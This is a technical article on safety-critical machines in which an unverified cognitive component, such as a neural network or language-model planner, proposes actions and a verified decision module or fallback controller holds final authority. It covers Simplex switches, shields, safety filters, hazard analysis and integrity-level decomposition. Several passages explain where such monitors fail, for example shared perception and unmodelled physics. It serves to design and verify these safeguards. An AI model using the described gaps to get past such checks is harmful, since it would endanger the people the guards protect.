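# Safety-critical systems that pair a cognitive architecture with a decision module: design, interfaces, verification and failure modes

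## The parts of the system and why they are paired

Cars, aircraft, ships and robots increasingly rely on software that perceives, reasons or plans in ways that nobody can fully verify. Engineers can measure how well such software usually performs, but they cannot show that its output will be safe in every situation the machine may encounter. In a safety-critical system, a failure can injure or kill people, so one long-established approach is to let the software propose actions but not make the final decision.

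The design has three parts besides the physical machine. The *cognitive component* perceives, reasons or plans, and nobody can fully verify it. The *fallback controller* is simple, and engineers have verified it for a stated range of conditions. The *decision module* is the logic between these two and the actuators (the motors, brakes and control surfaces). It determines whether the machine receives the cognitive component's command, an altered version of that command, or the fallback's command. The version of this design that switches between two controllers is called the *Simplex architecture*. *Runtime assurance* is the wider practice of keeping a system safe in operation by monitoring an unverified component and overriding it when needed.

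Names vary from paper to paper. The cognitive component may be called the advanced, complex or primary controller, and the fallback may be called the baseline, backup or safety controller. Control engineers call the physical machine the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot among the possible primary controllers, along with neural networks and complex control software, which suggests that the pattern depends little on how the primary controller works.

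### One command, from sensor to brake

In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) considers a small car moving at 3 metres per second straight towards a wall 3 metres away.

Sensors report distance and speed. Software called the estimator uses these readings to estimate the car's position, with a tolerance of 0.25 metres in Crenshaw's example. Both controllers receive the estimate. Suppose the cognitive component has planned a path round the wall and proposes to hold speed briefly before steering left, while the fallback controller proposes to brake. The decision module receives both commands and sends one to the actuators. The estimator also receives that command, which it needs to predict the car's next position. The car then moves, and the loop repeats with new sensor readings.

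Checking only the present state would be useless here, because the car can be safe when measured and hit the wall a second later. Under Crenshaw's criterion, the complex controller's command can be accepted only if the simple controller could still keep the car safe afterwards. A car braking at a steady rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, require a self-driving car that is pulling over to keep at least that distance from its stopping point. Their decision module checks whether the car would still meet this condition after two control cycles of full acceleration, the worst case for the unverified controller. It checks two cycles because a switch ordered in one cycle takes effect only in the next.

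In an illustrative example, Crenshaw's car brakes at 3 m/s², accelerates at up to 2 m/s², runs a control cycle every 0.1 seconds, and must stop half a metre short of the wall. At 3 m/s it needs 1.5 metres to brake plus the half-metre margin, so it has 1 metre to spare when the wall is 3 metres away. But after two cycles of full acceleration it would be travelling at 3.4 m/s and would need 2.43 metres, including the margin, with only 2.36 left. The decision module therefore hands control to the fallback, which brakes. If the wall were 4 metres away, the car would have 3.36 metres left after those two cycles, and the decision module would let the cognitive component's command through.

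The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from the larger set of admissible states, which are those that break no safety limit at the moment. A car 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it can no longer stop in time.

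The cognitive component in the example may have been about to turn the car away with room to spare. If so, the override was a *false intervention*, meaning that the decision module overrode a safe command. A check based on the worst the car could physically do cannot distinguish this case from one where the car would not have turned in time. A check on the actual steering plan could, but it would need a model of how the car turns, which would add code to verify.

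The braking rate also depends on an assumption about the road. On ice, the car might brake at a third of that rate. Crenshaw points out that automotive sensors cannot detect ice directly, only its effects, such as wheel slip. Any guarantee therefore holds only within an *operational domain*, the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which the system is meant to work.

### Three kinds of cognitive component

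Symbolic architectures reason over explicit facts and rules that a person can read. A cognitive architecture in this older sense is a fixed, task-independent set of memories and processes, to which a programmer adds knowledge about a particular task. Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, wrote a copilot for an air taxi in Soar. The copilot compares the satellite position with readings from lidar and inertial sensors, warns the pilot when they disagree, and suggests other landing sites if the pad is blocked. The pilot makes the final decision. BDI agents, a related family, choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a delivery robot might hold the belief that a corridor is blocked, the desire to reach a ward, and the intention to take the lift.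 Symbolic components are the easiest of the three kinds to verify. Bhattacharyya and colleagues translated their Soar rules for a model checker, a program that explores every reachable behaviour of a model to test a stated property. But Soar can learn new rules in use, and a proof about rules does not establish that the facts they receive from the sensors are true.

Learned perception and control replace written rules with a neural network fitted to data. The running example in *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) is an emergency-braking system that uses machine learning to turn sensor data into a model of the positions, outlines and motions of nearby cars and cyclists. The model may omit a cyclist or contain a "ghost" object that is not there. Rueß and Burton trace the difficulty to several sources, including training data that may not represent the road, uncertain generalisation beyond that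 data, and sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, sometimes of a single pixel. Other networks produce steering or thrust commands directly. Neither kind of network contains a rule that an engineer could read and check against a requirement.

Language and vision-language planners are the newest kind. A language model turns an instruction such as "park by the loading bay" into a sequence of steps, and a vision-language model also takes camera images. Their output is often text, code or a list of waypoints, so other software must translate it into motion before a stopping-distance check can be applied. A plan can also move the vehicle gently and still be wrong about which bay to use or who is standing in it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex arrangement for learning-enabled controllers and describes it as separating capability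 from authority, with the controller proposing actions but having only conditional power to carry them out. *GURU* (2026) extends the pattern from a single control loop to a hierarchy in engineering and operations. Learned agents are the unverified tier, validated solvers or detect-and-avoid algorithms are the verified tier, and a rules engine is the decision module.

### Two meanings of "decision module"

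The decision module in all these examples is a switch that guards the actuators. The term can also mean a decision-support model that narrows a cognitive architecture's choices before it acts. Dreany (2018), in *Safety Engineering of Computational Cognitive Architectures within Safety-Critical Systems*, applied such a model to an unmanned surface vessel. The model uses techniques including machine learning, fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms, so it may itself be hard to verify. Without a separate guard at the actuators, a bad choice that the model lets through reaches the rudder unchecked. Rueß and Burton use "AI decision module" in a third sense, for the part of their braking system that assesses the situation, which belongs to the cognitive component. From here on, "decision module" means the switch.

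### Why testing alone cannot suffice

Testing the cognitive component enough to justify giving it full control, instead of pairing it with a decision module, would take too many hours.

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ hours. For 99% confidence, T is about 4.6/λ hours, as Ladkin (2015) tabulates in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

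Civil aviation commonly sets its target for catastrophic failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, the required test time of 3/λ is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years, with no failures or software changes. Testing is practical for more modest targets, such as 10⁻⁴ per hour, which requires 30,000 hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles can cover that in under two weeks.

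The method remains impractical even when testers fix bugs as they find them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli fitted a standard reliability growth model to data from six programs whose failure rates fell as bugs were removed. For one program, the model implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli found that testing faster than real time helps with slow systems, but a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much.

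The 3/λ rule is also generous, because it holds only under conditions that Ladkin sets out in detail:

- Failures must follow a memoryless process, so that the chance of failing in the next hour does not depend on what has happened so far. Software that carries data over from earlier operation can break this condition.
- The inputs in testing must have the same distribution as the inputs in later use.
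- The software must start each run from a known state, or the testers must recognise and exclude the runs where it did not.
- Testers must detect every failure, including any that another failure masks.
- No unnoticed feature of the environment may affect the result.

The last condition is easy to break. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. The condition on inputs is probably the hardest to meet for a vehicle with learned perception, since roads, weather and other vehicles all change after the test ends. Retraining the network also produces a different program, so the earlier test hours no longer straightforwardly apply.

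### Using simplicity to control complexity

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade industrial control software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because an upgrade might stop the line. The usual protection, having several computers vote on the output, made the problem worse. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted the upgraded ones; if they upgraded the majority, a bug could bring down the system. Simplex instead keeps a trusted safety controller running beside the new software. In a demonstration, the system balanced a rod on a moving cart while audience members planted bugs in the running controller, and the bugs did not degrade the control.

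Sha (2001) gave the general argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, asking whether building software in several diverse versions makes a system more robust. The reasoning starts from three postulates, which Foo sets out in slides with the same title: complexity causes bugs, some bugs take more effort to find than others, and every budget is finite. A simple model then makes the failure rate proportional to complexity (C) divided by development effort (E), so reliability over a fixed period is e^(−C/E) in suitable units.

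In the model, one team that spends a budget of 10 on a program of complexity 1 reaches a reliability of 0.905. If three teams split the budget equally, each program reaches only 0.741. A majority vote among the three is right with probability 0.833, which is worse than the single program, even on the favourable assumption that they fail independently. Spending half the budget on a program with a tenth of the complexity gives that program alone a reliability of 0.980. These numbers only illustrate the model, but they show why Sha emphasised a small, reliable core rather than diversity as such.

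A verified core can keep the system's output correct even when the complex part is unverified. Sha (2008) illustrates this with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified routine that cannot add, drop or alter items. They also set a timer and check in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person took that program's place.

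Driving has no such check, because no quick test can establish that a steering command is correct. Sha instead proposes checking whether the command would leave the system within the range of states in which the simple controller can keep it stable. The decision module rejects any command that might lead outside that range and accepts the rest. This allows complex software wherever it cannot do harm. The cognitive component may still drive slowly, jerkily or to the wrong address, because the guarantee covers safety and not performance. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which pairs new and sophisticated flight-control software with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha says that under the new software, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the old laws can handle.

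The argument depends on three properties that Sha says must be verified: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. The early design did not secure all of these by itself. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that it guards only against faults in the complex controller, so a fault in a shared operating system can stop the fallback or the decision module and remove the protection.

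Shared sensing is the harder case for machines with learned perception. Crenshaw notes that Simplex could not have saved the balancing rod from a faulty sensor, because the decision module can protect only properties it can observe. If the car's distance to the wall comes from the same neural network that plans its path, and the network misses the wall, the decision module wrongly calculates that the car has room to stop, and the fallback never brakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by applying the Simplex pattern to perception as well as control. In any such design, the decision module's inputs and their source limit what its verified logic can guarantee.

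## Deciding what the decision module must guarantee

A fully verified decision module can still enforce the wrong rule. For example, a limit on steering angle will not stop a car from driving straight into a wall. Engineers therefore set the requirements before they write the logic. They list the losses and hazards, find the commands that lead to those hazards, and define the operational domain. They then write each requirement as a condition on quantities the module can measure in time to act.

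### From losses to constraints

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged vehicle or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Designers have at least some control over hazards, but often not over the other contributors to a loss. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction, but they can influence whether the plant releases radioactive material.

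By this definition, "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard. The hazard would be a car that comes too close to an obstacle. An analysis that starts from brake failure could miss cases where the brakes work but never receive a command. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, because the description is supposed to define what unsafe means. They suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

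Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that aircraft must keep it. A further constraint is that if aircraft do come too close, something must detect this and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas would not name a device at this stage, since that could hide better solutions. Some constraints may turn out to need a different hull or a lower speed limit instead of a decision module.

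### Two methods of hazard analysis

Car makers commonly use the hazard analysis and risk assessment procedure in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Analysts rate each hazard in a given driving situation for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means people can hardly avoid the harm). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). A sudden swerve at motorway speed might rate S3, E4 and C3, which would make it ASIL D. If an attentive driver could usually correct it, controllability would fall to C2 and the level to ASIL C.

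*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator, applied this procedure to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The system's five hazards ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D if the driver stayed engaged. All five were ASIL D if the driver might not be paying attention or if the car did not need a driver to watch the road.

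An integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a part, but it does not identify the commands to block. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for those. Analysts draw the machine as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then ask when each command would be hazardous. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four possibilities:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
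- It gives a command that causes a hazard.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

Becker and colleagues used STPA alongside an older method, the hazard and operability study, which combines each function of a system with guidewords such as "more than intended" or "incorrect direction". They applied seven guidewords to 24 functions and identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. Using STPA, they examined six commands and found 48 unsafe control actions, 21 of them by the driver. The two methods produced almost the same list of hazards for the whole vehicle. STPA added the hazard of a car that neither the driver nor the system is steering, which the analysts then folded into a broader hazard about poor handovers.

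The methods differed more in how they treated timing. None of the seven guidewords covered a command that starts late, while the STPA worksheet included late starts and excessive duration for every steering correction. This gap partly reflects the choice of guidewords, since analysts can add more to the older method. In practice the methods complement each other, because analysts can use STPA to identify dangerous commands and the risk assessment to assign their integrity levels. For autonomous ships, *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Voutzoulidis and Tigkas) runs STPA in parallel with fault-tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

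A correct command issued at the wrong time can destroy a machine even when every component works. Slides published by INCOSE, a systems-engineering society, describe how the Mars Polar Lander was lost this way. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The software requirements did not mention the false signals that the legs produced as they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

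Learned perception creates a similar problem, because a network that misses a cyclist may be working exactly as designed. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, point out that ISO 26262 addresses risks from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses hazards from functions that perform too poorly for their task, so an analysis of a cognitive component needs both standards.

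Engineers should also apply the four STPA questions to the decision module's command to switch to the fallback controller. The module might not switch when the car is about to leave the recoverable set, or might switch too late. It might brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind, which would make the false intervention an unsafe control action. Or it might hand control back too soon, while the car is still moving towards the wall.

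### Writing a condition that the decision module can check

Designers can turn a list of unsafe commands into requirements only after they fix the operational domain. "Stop before reaching an obstacle" has no definite meaning until they state the highest speed, the worst road surface and the fastest obstacle. The domain also needs boundaries that can be checked. A vessel can estimate wave height from its own motion, so its decision module can respond when the sea becomes too rough. If the vessel cannot reliably measure visibility, a person ashore must check the weather before departure, and the guarantee then depends partly on that person.

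A requirement is ready for the decision module when it passes four tests:

- It refers only to quantities that the machine measures, with a known error, through sensors that the decision module can rely on.
- It gives a threshold, so that two engineers with the same readings would reach the same verdict.
- The fallback controller has a response that prevents the hazard from every state in which the condition can trigger.
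- The condition triggers early enough for that response to work.

To pass the last test, the times needed to sense the condition, decide, get the actuators to react and complete the fallback's manoeuvre must add up to less than the time left before the hazard occurs. The requirement "Do not endanger cyclists" fails immediately because it specifies nothing to measure. "Switch to the fallback when an object in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance plus 2 metres" could pass if the radar is accurate enough and the margin covers the delays.

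Gleirscher and Calinescu, in *Verification of deciding requirements*, take this approach for robots that share a work cell with people. Their safety controller uses simple rules that pair a detected event with a response. If an operator walks into the cell at the wrong moment, the controller switches the robot to a safer mode, then restores normal work once the danger has passed. The guarantee depends on three stated assumptions: the tracking system correctly reports who is where, people behave within reasonable limits, and the robot obeys a stop signal within milliseconds. Engineers have to support each assumption with separate evidence, because a proof about the controller can't establish them.

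They also require the controller to minimise the probability of obstructing work unnecessarily. Without a requirement like this, a decision module that never let the robot move would satisfy every safety rule. Verification includes translating such requirements into temporal logic so that a model checker can test them.

### Bounding the parameters of an unmanned vessel

Dreany's thesis at George Washington University, *Safety Engineering of Computational Cognitive Architectures within Safety-Critical Systems*, addresses the same problem from inside the cognitive component. The AI software on Dreany's unmanned surface vessel can behave differently in the same situation. The intelligent decision support model searches for key safety parameters, which are measurable quantities that engineers can use to judge whether the vessel is performing safely. The model then bounds the cognitive architecture's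 decisions about those parameters. Dreany studied the vessel's safety performance in simulation and in a real maritime environment.

The approach is appealing because a bounded parameter looks much like a checkable requirement. If distance to the nearest vessel is a key parameter with a lower bound of 50 metres, the cognitive architecture can choose any route that keeps at least that distance. The difficulty is in how the model sets its bounds.

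Some of its techniques are harder to verify than others. Fuzzy logic replaces yes-or-no categories with degrees. A rule might treat a vessel 50 metres away as fully "near", one 80 metres away as near to degree 0.7, and one 150 metres away as not near at all. A fixed set of such rules always gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can examine its whole range. Genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeated selection and variation, and machine learning also cause little trouble if they only propose bounds during design, because engineers can then review the proposed numbers, freeze them and verify the result.

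Dreany describes the aim as a "dynamically changing" model. If the model keeps adjusting the bounds at sea, a proof that 50 metres is enough does not cover a bound that the software has since relaxed to 30. One remedy would be to put fixed outer limits in a separate decision module and allow the adaptive model only to tighten them. A mistake by the model could then make the vessel slow or overcautious, but could not take it past the verified limit.

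### A worked example for a surface vessel

Suppose a small unmanned vessel travels at 5 metres per second in sheltered water. Its fallback controller cuts forward thrust and brings it to a stop in 20 seconds, over 50 metres. Another vessel is crossing at right angles, on course to meet it in 60 seconds at a point 300 metres ahead. To stop 50 metres short of that point, the unmanned vessel must start braking when it is 100 metres away, which is 40 seconds from now. If the radar needs 15 seconds to establish the other vessel's course, 25 seconds remain for the decision and the engine's response.

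The table shows the same reasoning for other hazards. All the numbers are illustrative, and no simple condition captures the hazards in the last two rows.

| Hazard | Unsafe command | Measurable condition | Required response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel comes within 50 m of a crossing vessel | Turn or stop ordered too late | Predicted closest approach under 50 m, less than 60 s away | Start stopping within 40 s |
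| Vessel enters water less than 2 m deep | Course set towards a shoal | Charted depth, corrected for tide, under 2 m within the next 100 m | Start stopping within 8 s, which leaves a 10 m margin |
| Vessel heels beyond 35° | Hard turn held too long | Heel above 20° during a turn | Start centring the rudder within 0.5 s, if heel can grow by 10° a second and the rudder takes 1 s |
| Vessel is under way with nobody in control | Software releases control before the shore operator accepts it | No acceptance signal from shore | Keep control, and start stopping 10 s after the request |
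| Vessel comes within 50 m of one that turns unexpectedly | Crossing ahead of a vessel on the assumption that it will hold its course | **None** until the other vessel starts to turn | May be shorter than the 20 s needed to stop |
| Vessel runs over a trawler's net | Passing close astern of a trawler mistaken for an ordinary motor vessel | **None** from radar, which shows the hull but not the net | Unknown, because nothing triggers a response |

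The handover row reflects a known weak point. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) finds that unsafe commands by human supervisors of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

Misreading another vessel's intention is harder to handle, because a prediction of closest approach usually assumes that both vessels will hold their course and speed. The decision module could instead assume that any nearby vessel might turn towards its own vessel at any moment. That condition is measurable, but applying it in a busy harbour would make the vessel stop constantly. Stopping can also be wrong, because in some encounters the international collision rules require one vessel to hold its course and speed so that the other can steer round it. Zhang and colleagues describe how people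 apply these rules by assessing the situation, deciding which rule applies and then acting. A range measurement can support the assessment, but it cannot establish what the other skipper intends.

Ship designers have a more general procedure for deciding how to treat such cases. DNV, a ship classification society, developed a risk assessment tool for the European Maritime Safety Agency in which analysts describe the automation, analyse its hazards and the available mitigations, evaluate the remaining risk and then address how to control it. If a hazard has no checkable condition, protection against it would have to come from outside the decision module, perhaps from a restricted route or a remote operator with enough time to act.

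### Dividing the integrity level between the parts

Once a requirement has a checkable condition, engineers can divide its integrity level between the parts, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two redundant requirements at levels D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in "ASIL B(D)", because they must still integrate and test the combined parts to level D. The targets for random hardware failures also stay the same.

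In a car with no attentive driver, the requirement that steering must never push the car out of its lane is rated ASIL D. Suppose a neural network plans the steering and a simple limiter blocks any command that would take the car over the line. Engineers can develop the network to QM(D) and the limiter to ASIL D(D). The limiter, the fallback controller and the sensors they depend on must then keep the car in its lane whatever the network commands. An equal split would instead require the network to meet ASIL B(D). Putzer and Wozniak cite a study by Salay and colleagues which found that most of ISO 26262's methods for developing software units could apply to machine learning, though seven needed adapting. They also note that the standard did not define how to apply AI safely, and that engineers had traditionally kept machine learning out of safety functions.

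The uneven split resembles an earlier design in *Controller Architecture for Safe Cognitive Technical Systems* (Kain, Ding and colleagues, 2007), which divides a cognitive controller into an operational part that provides certified safety and a strategic part that computes plans from models and learned knowledge.

The division is valid only if the parts are sufficiently independent. As in Simplex, faults in the network must not spread to the limiter. No plausible common-cause failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can be allowed to defeat both. The steering motor keeps the full ASIL D because it receives its commands after the limiter has acted.

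Dividing the integrity level between two components also fails when they share perception. If the limiter takes the car's lane position from the network that plans the steering, that network is in effect subject to an ASIL D requirement. The limiter needs a separate source of lane position that engineers can develop to ASIL D. The trawler's net in the table is a more extreme case of the same problem. Only the cognitive component has any chance of recognising the danger, so no second component can take a share of the integrity level.

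## Choosing where final authority lies

Suppose the car from the first example is again 3 metres from the wall, moving at 3 m/s, and its neural network orders full acceleration. Every sound design keeps that order from reaching the motor, but the designs differ in what happens instead:

- A Simplex switch discards the order, and the fallback controller brakes.
- A *safety filter* changes the order as little as it can while keeping the car safe.
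- A *shield* has already removed full acceleration from the actions that the network may choose.
- A checker rejects the plan, and the planner has to produce another.
- An arbiter hands the car to a second complete driving system, which might steer round the wall.

### Replacing or trimming the command

Simplex needs little computing while the machine runs, because engineers do most of the work beforehand. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of runtime assurance and chose Simplex for small onboard computers with strict deadlines. Their wheeled robot ran a control cycle every 50 milliseconds, and its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Verifying one version of the fallback controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and they examined 24 versions.

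Giving the decision module final authority can reduce performance. If engineers can prove recovery from only a small set of states, the module has to intervene early, often when the network would have stayed safe without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a system in which a backup controller takes over before a learned one can leave a verified safe set. The effect on performance varied by task. In one simulated cart-and-pole task, the system had a perfect safety score but an average reward of only 31, while a method that instead penalised unsafe behaviour during training earned 171 with a safety probability of 0.81. In a task with a car on a hill, the backup system earned 91 and the penalty method 73. In another test, the system was perfectly safe, but the backup took over at every step, so the learned controller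 never had control.

A proof also covers only the physics that engineers put into it. Jäger and colleagues required their robot to stay within 1 metre of its path while they injected steering faults. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, checking one control cycle ahead was enough in every run. On the real robot, the same check let it stray by up to 11.4 metres. Only a check 15 cycles (0.75 seconds) ahead kept it within the limit in every configuration on the circular test tracks. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay.

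A safety filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. It picks the command closest to the proposal from those that satisfy the safety condition. In the wall example, with the same two-cycle check, a filter would cut the acceleration from 2 m/s² to about 1.7 m/s² and let the car continue, whereas Simplex would brake. The filter would then reduce the acceleration further in later cycles as the car got closer to the wall. A filter suits machines for which an abrupt switch is itself dangerous, such as a car with a lorry close behind.

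Jäger and colleagues list several drawbacks of safety filters. The optimisation is quick if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but otherwise the solver may miss its deadline. Conflicting constraints can leave the solver with no permitted command. Near the edge of the safe set, a constraint can switch on and off rapidly, which makes the controls chatter and wears out the actuators. Most filters express safety through a barrier function, a formula whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited actuators is still an open problem.

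Blending the two controllers, with the fallback given more weight as danger approaches, can cause a collision that either controller alone would avoid. If the network steers left round a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mix drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues cite this kind of cancellation as one reason blended designs are hard to certify.

### Removing unsafe actions in advance

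*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build shields for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, for example that a valve stays open for at least three seconds once it opens. They then build a coarse, finite-state model of the environment and treat safety as a game in which the environment moves, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule.

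Before the learning starts, an algorithm solves this game by finding every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield forbids any action that leaves this set. The set has the same role as the recoverable set in Simplex, but no engineer has to design the fallback, because the solution always includes a safe action.

The shield can be placed before the learner, to give it a list of safe actions, or after it, to correct unsafe choices. The first requires a planner that accepts such a list, while the second works with almost any planner. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, so a shield need not reduce performance, at least when the agent learns with it in place. The reason may be that the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error, which is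 the explanation *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers for its own results.

The same work trained agents in a grid world where they could slip into lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. With shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents earned high reward early and committed few violations. Some violations remained because a non-zero threshold permits some risk.

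Shields work best with a short list of actions, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly used them in grid worlds and games. In the paper's benchmarks, replacing an unsafe action did better than moving it to the nearest safe one or removing unsafe actions in advance. Those benchmarks tested agents that learn under a guard, so they are less useful for judging a planner trained elsewhere.

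The other limit is that engineers need a model of the environment before they can compute the shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the model from the agent's experience and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. An early estimate can be wrong, which matters far more on a road than in a simulator.

### Sending the plan back or changing drivers

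A checker can be much simpler than a planner if the planner has to justify its proposals. Certified Control, a variant of Simplex by Jackson and colleagues, works this way. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a main controller that attaches a certificate containing evidence that its action is safe, and a monitor that forwards the action only after approving the certificate. The evidence might be lidar readings that show an empty lane. The monitor would only have to confirm that those readings are genuine and cover the lane, without searching the scene itself.

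The planner in Aurora's self-driving lorries produces many candidate trajectories at once. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the software generates only trajectories the lorry can physically follow. It then ranks them with a model that learned from expert drivers, and hand-written rules limit the result. One rule is that the lorry must not avoid one collision by causing another. Because several candidates are available, the system can reject one without waiting for a new plan.

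A planner that offers one plan at a time needs time to make another if the first is rejected. The car in the wall example has 1 metre to spare at 3 m/s, so it must start braking within a third of a second. If its planner takes half a second per plan, a replacement will arrive too late, so the car still needs a fallback. Rejection and replanning suit slower decisions, such as a ship's route or the order of a robot's tasks.

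Arbitration suits machines for which stopping may be unsafe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than before, whereas a second driving system could take it to the next exit. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, calls its version Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary and the fallback are both complete driving systems. The guardian only checks whether the primary's trajectory is valid. If it is not, the car follows the fallback.

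The company presents this as a generalised majority vote. Three sensors can vote on whether to brake, but three systems that each estimate the shape of a lane may give three different answers, leaving no majority. Suppose the primary, the guardian and the fallback each err independently with probability ε. The car follows a bad trajectory only if at least two of them err. The probability of this is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote. If each errs once in a thousand decisions, the combination errs about three times in a million.

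Mobileye's slides state that the errors must be independent. If a tenth of each system's errors came from a shared cause, such as heavy snow, the combined rate would be about one in 10,000, more than thirty times worse. This assumption is the weak point of the safety argument for arbitration. Simplex relies largely on a proof about a simple fallback. In Mobileye's design, neither driving system is simple, so engineers have to build and run both and then show that they rarely fail together.

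Final authority can also rest with a person. Aniculaesei and colleagues tested a delivery vehicle whose monitor uses lidar to detect obstacles in a zone that depends on speed and steering angle. The monitor also checks that the camera image is sharp enough. If either check fails, the vehicle can make an emergency stop, and only a safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can release the brake. This arrangement is reasonable for a parcel van at low speed but would not help a car that had half a second to react.

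### Letting a symbolic agent decide

In all the arrangements so far, the cognitive component proposes and something else makes the final decision. A symbolic agent can instead make the decisions, using learned components only to perceive its surroundings or carry out skills it selects. In the delivery robot from the first section, for example, a neural network could detect that the corridor is blocked, the BDI agent could decide to take the lift, and a learned skill could press the button.

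*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues for this division. In its design, large pretrained models help build an explicit description of objects, their relations and their likely intentions. Symbolic reasoning then uses that description, and the learned models never control the machine directly. A model checker can test the agent's decisions, as with the Soar copilot, but not whether the facts behind them are true.

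The paper warns against treating uncertain predictions as facts. It also notes that information can be lost when software turns sensor data into symbols and when it turns decisions back into motion. For example, an agent that has no symbol for a wet floor cannot take the wet floor into account.

Authority over decisions is also different from authority over motors. The agent may correctly choose to press the lift button, but the learned skill may still swing the arm into a bystander. Perhaps for this reason, the design in the same paper keeps a Simplex layer underneath, with a verified controller that can take over. The reverse arrangement suits slow tasks with explicit rules and a modest number of skills, such as inspection or hospital deliveries. It is less flexible, since someone has to write the rules, but it needs little computing at the decision step.

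### What Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye disclose

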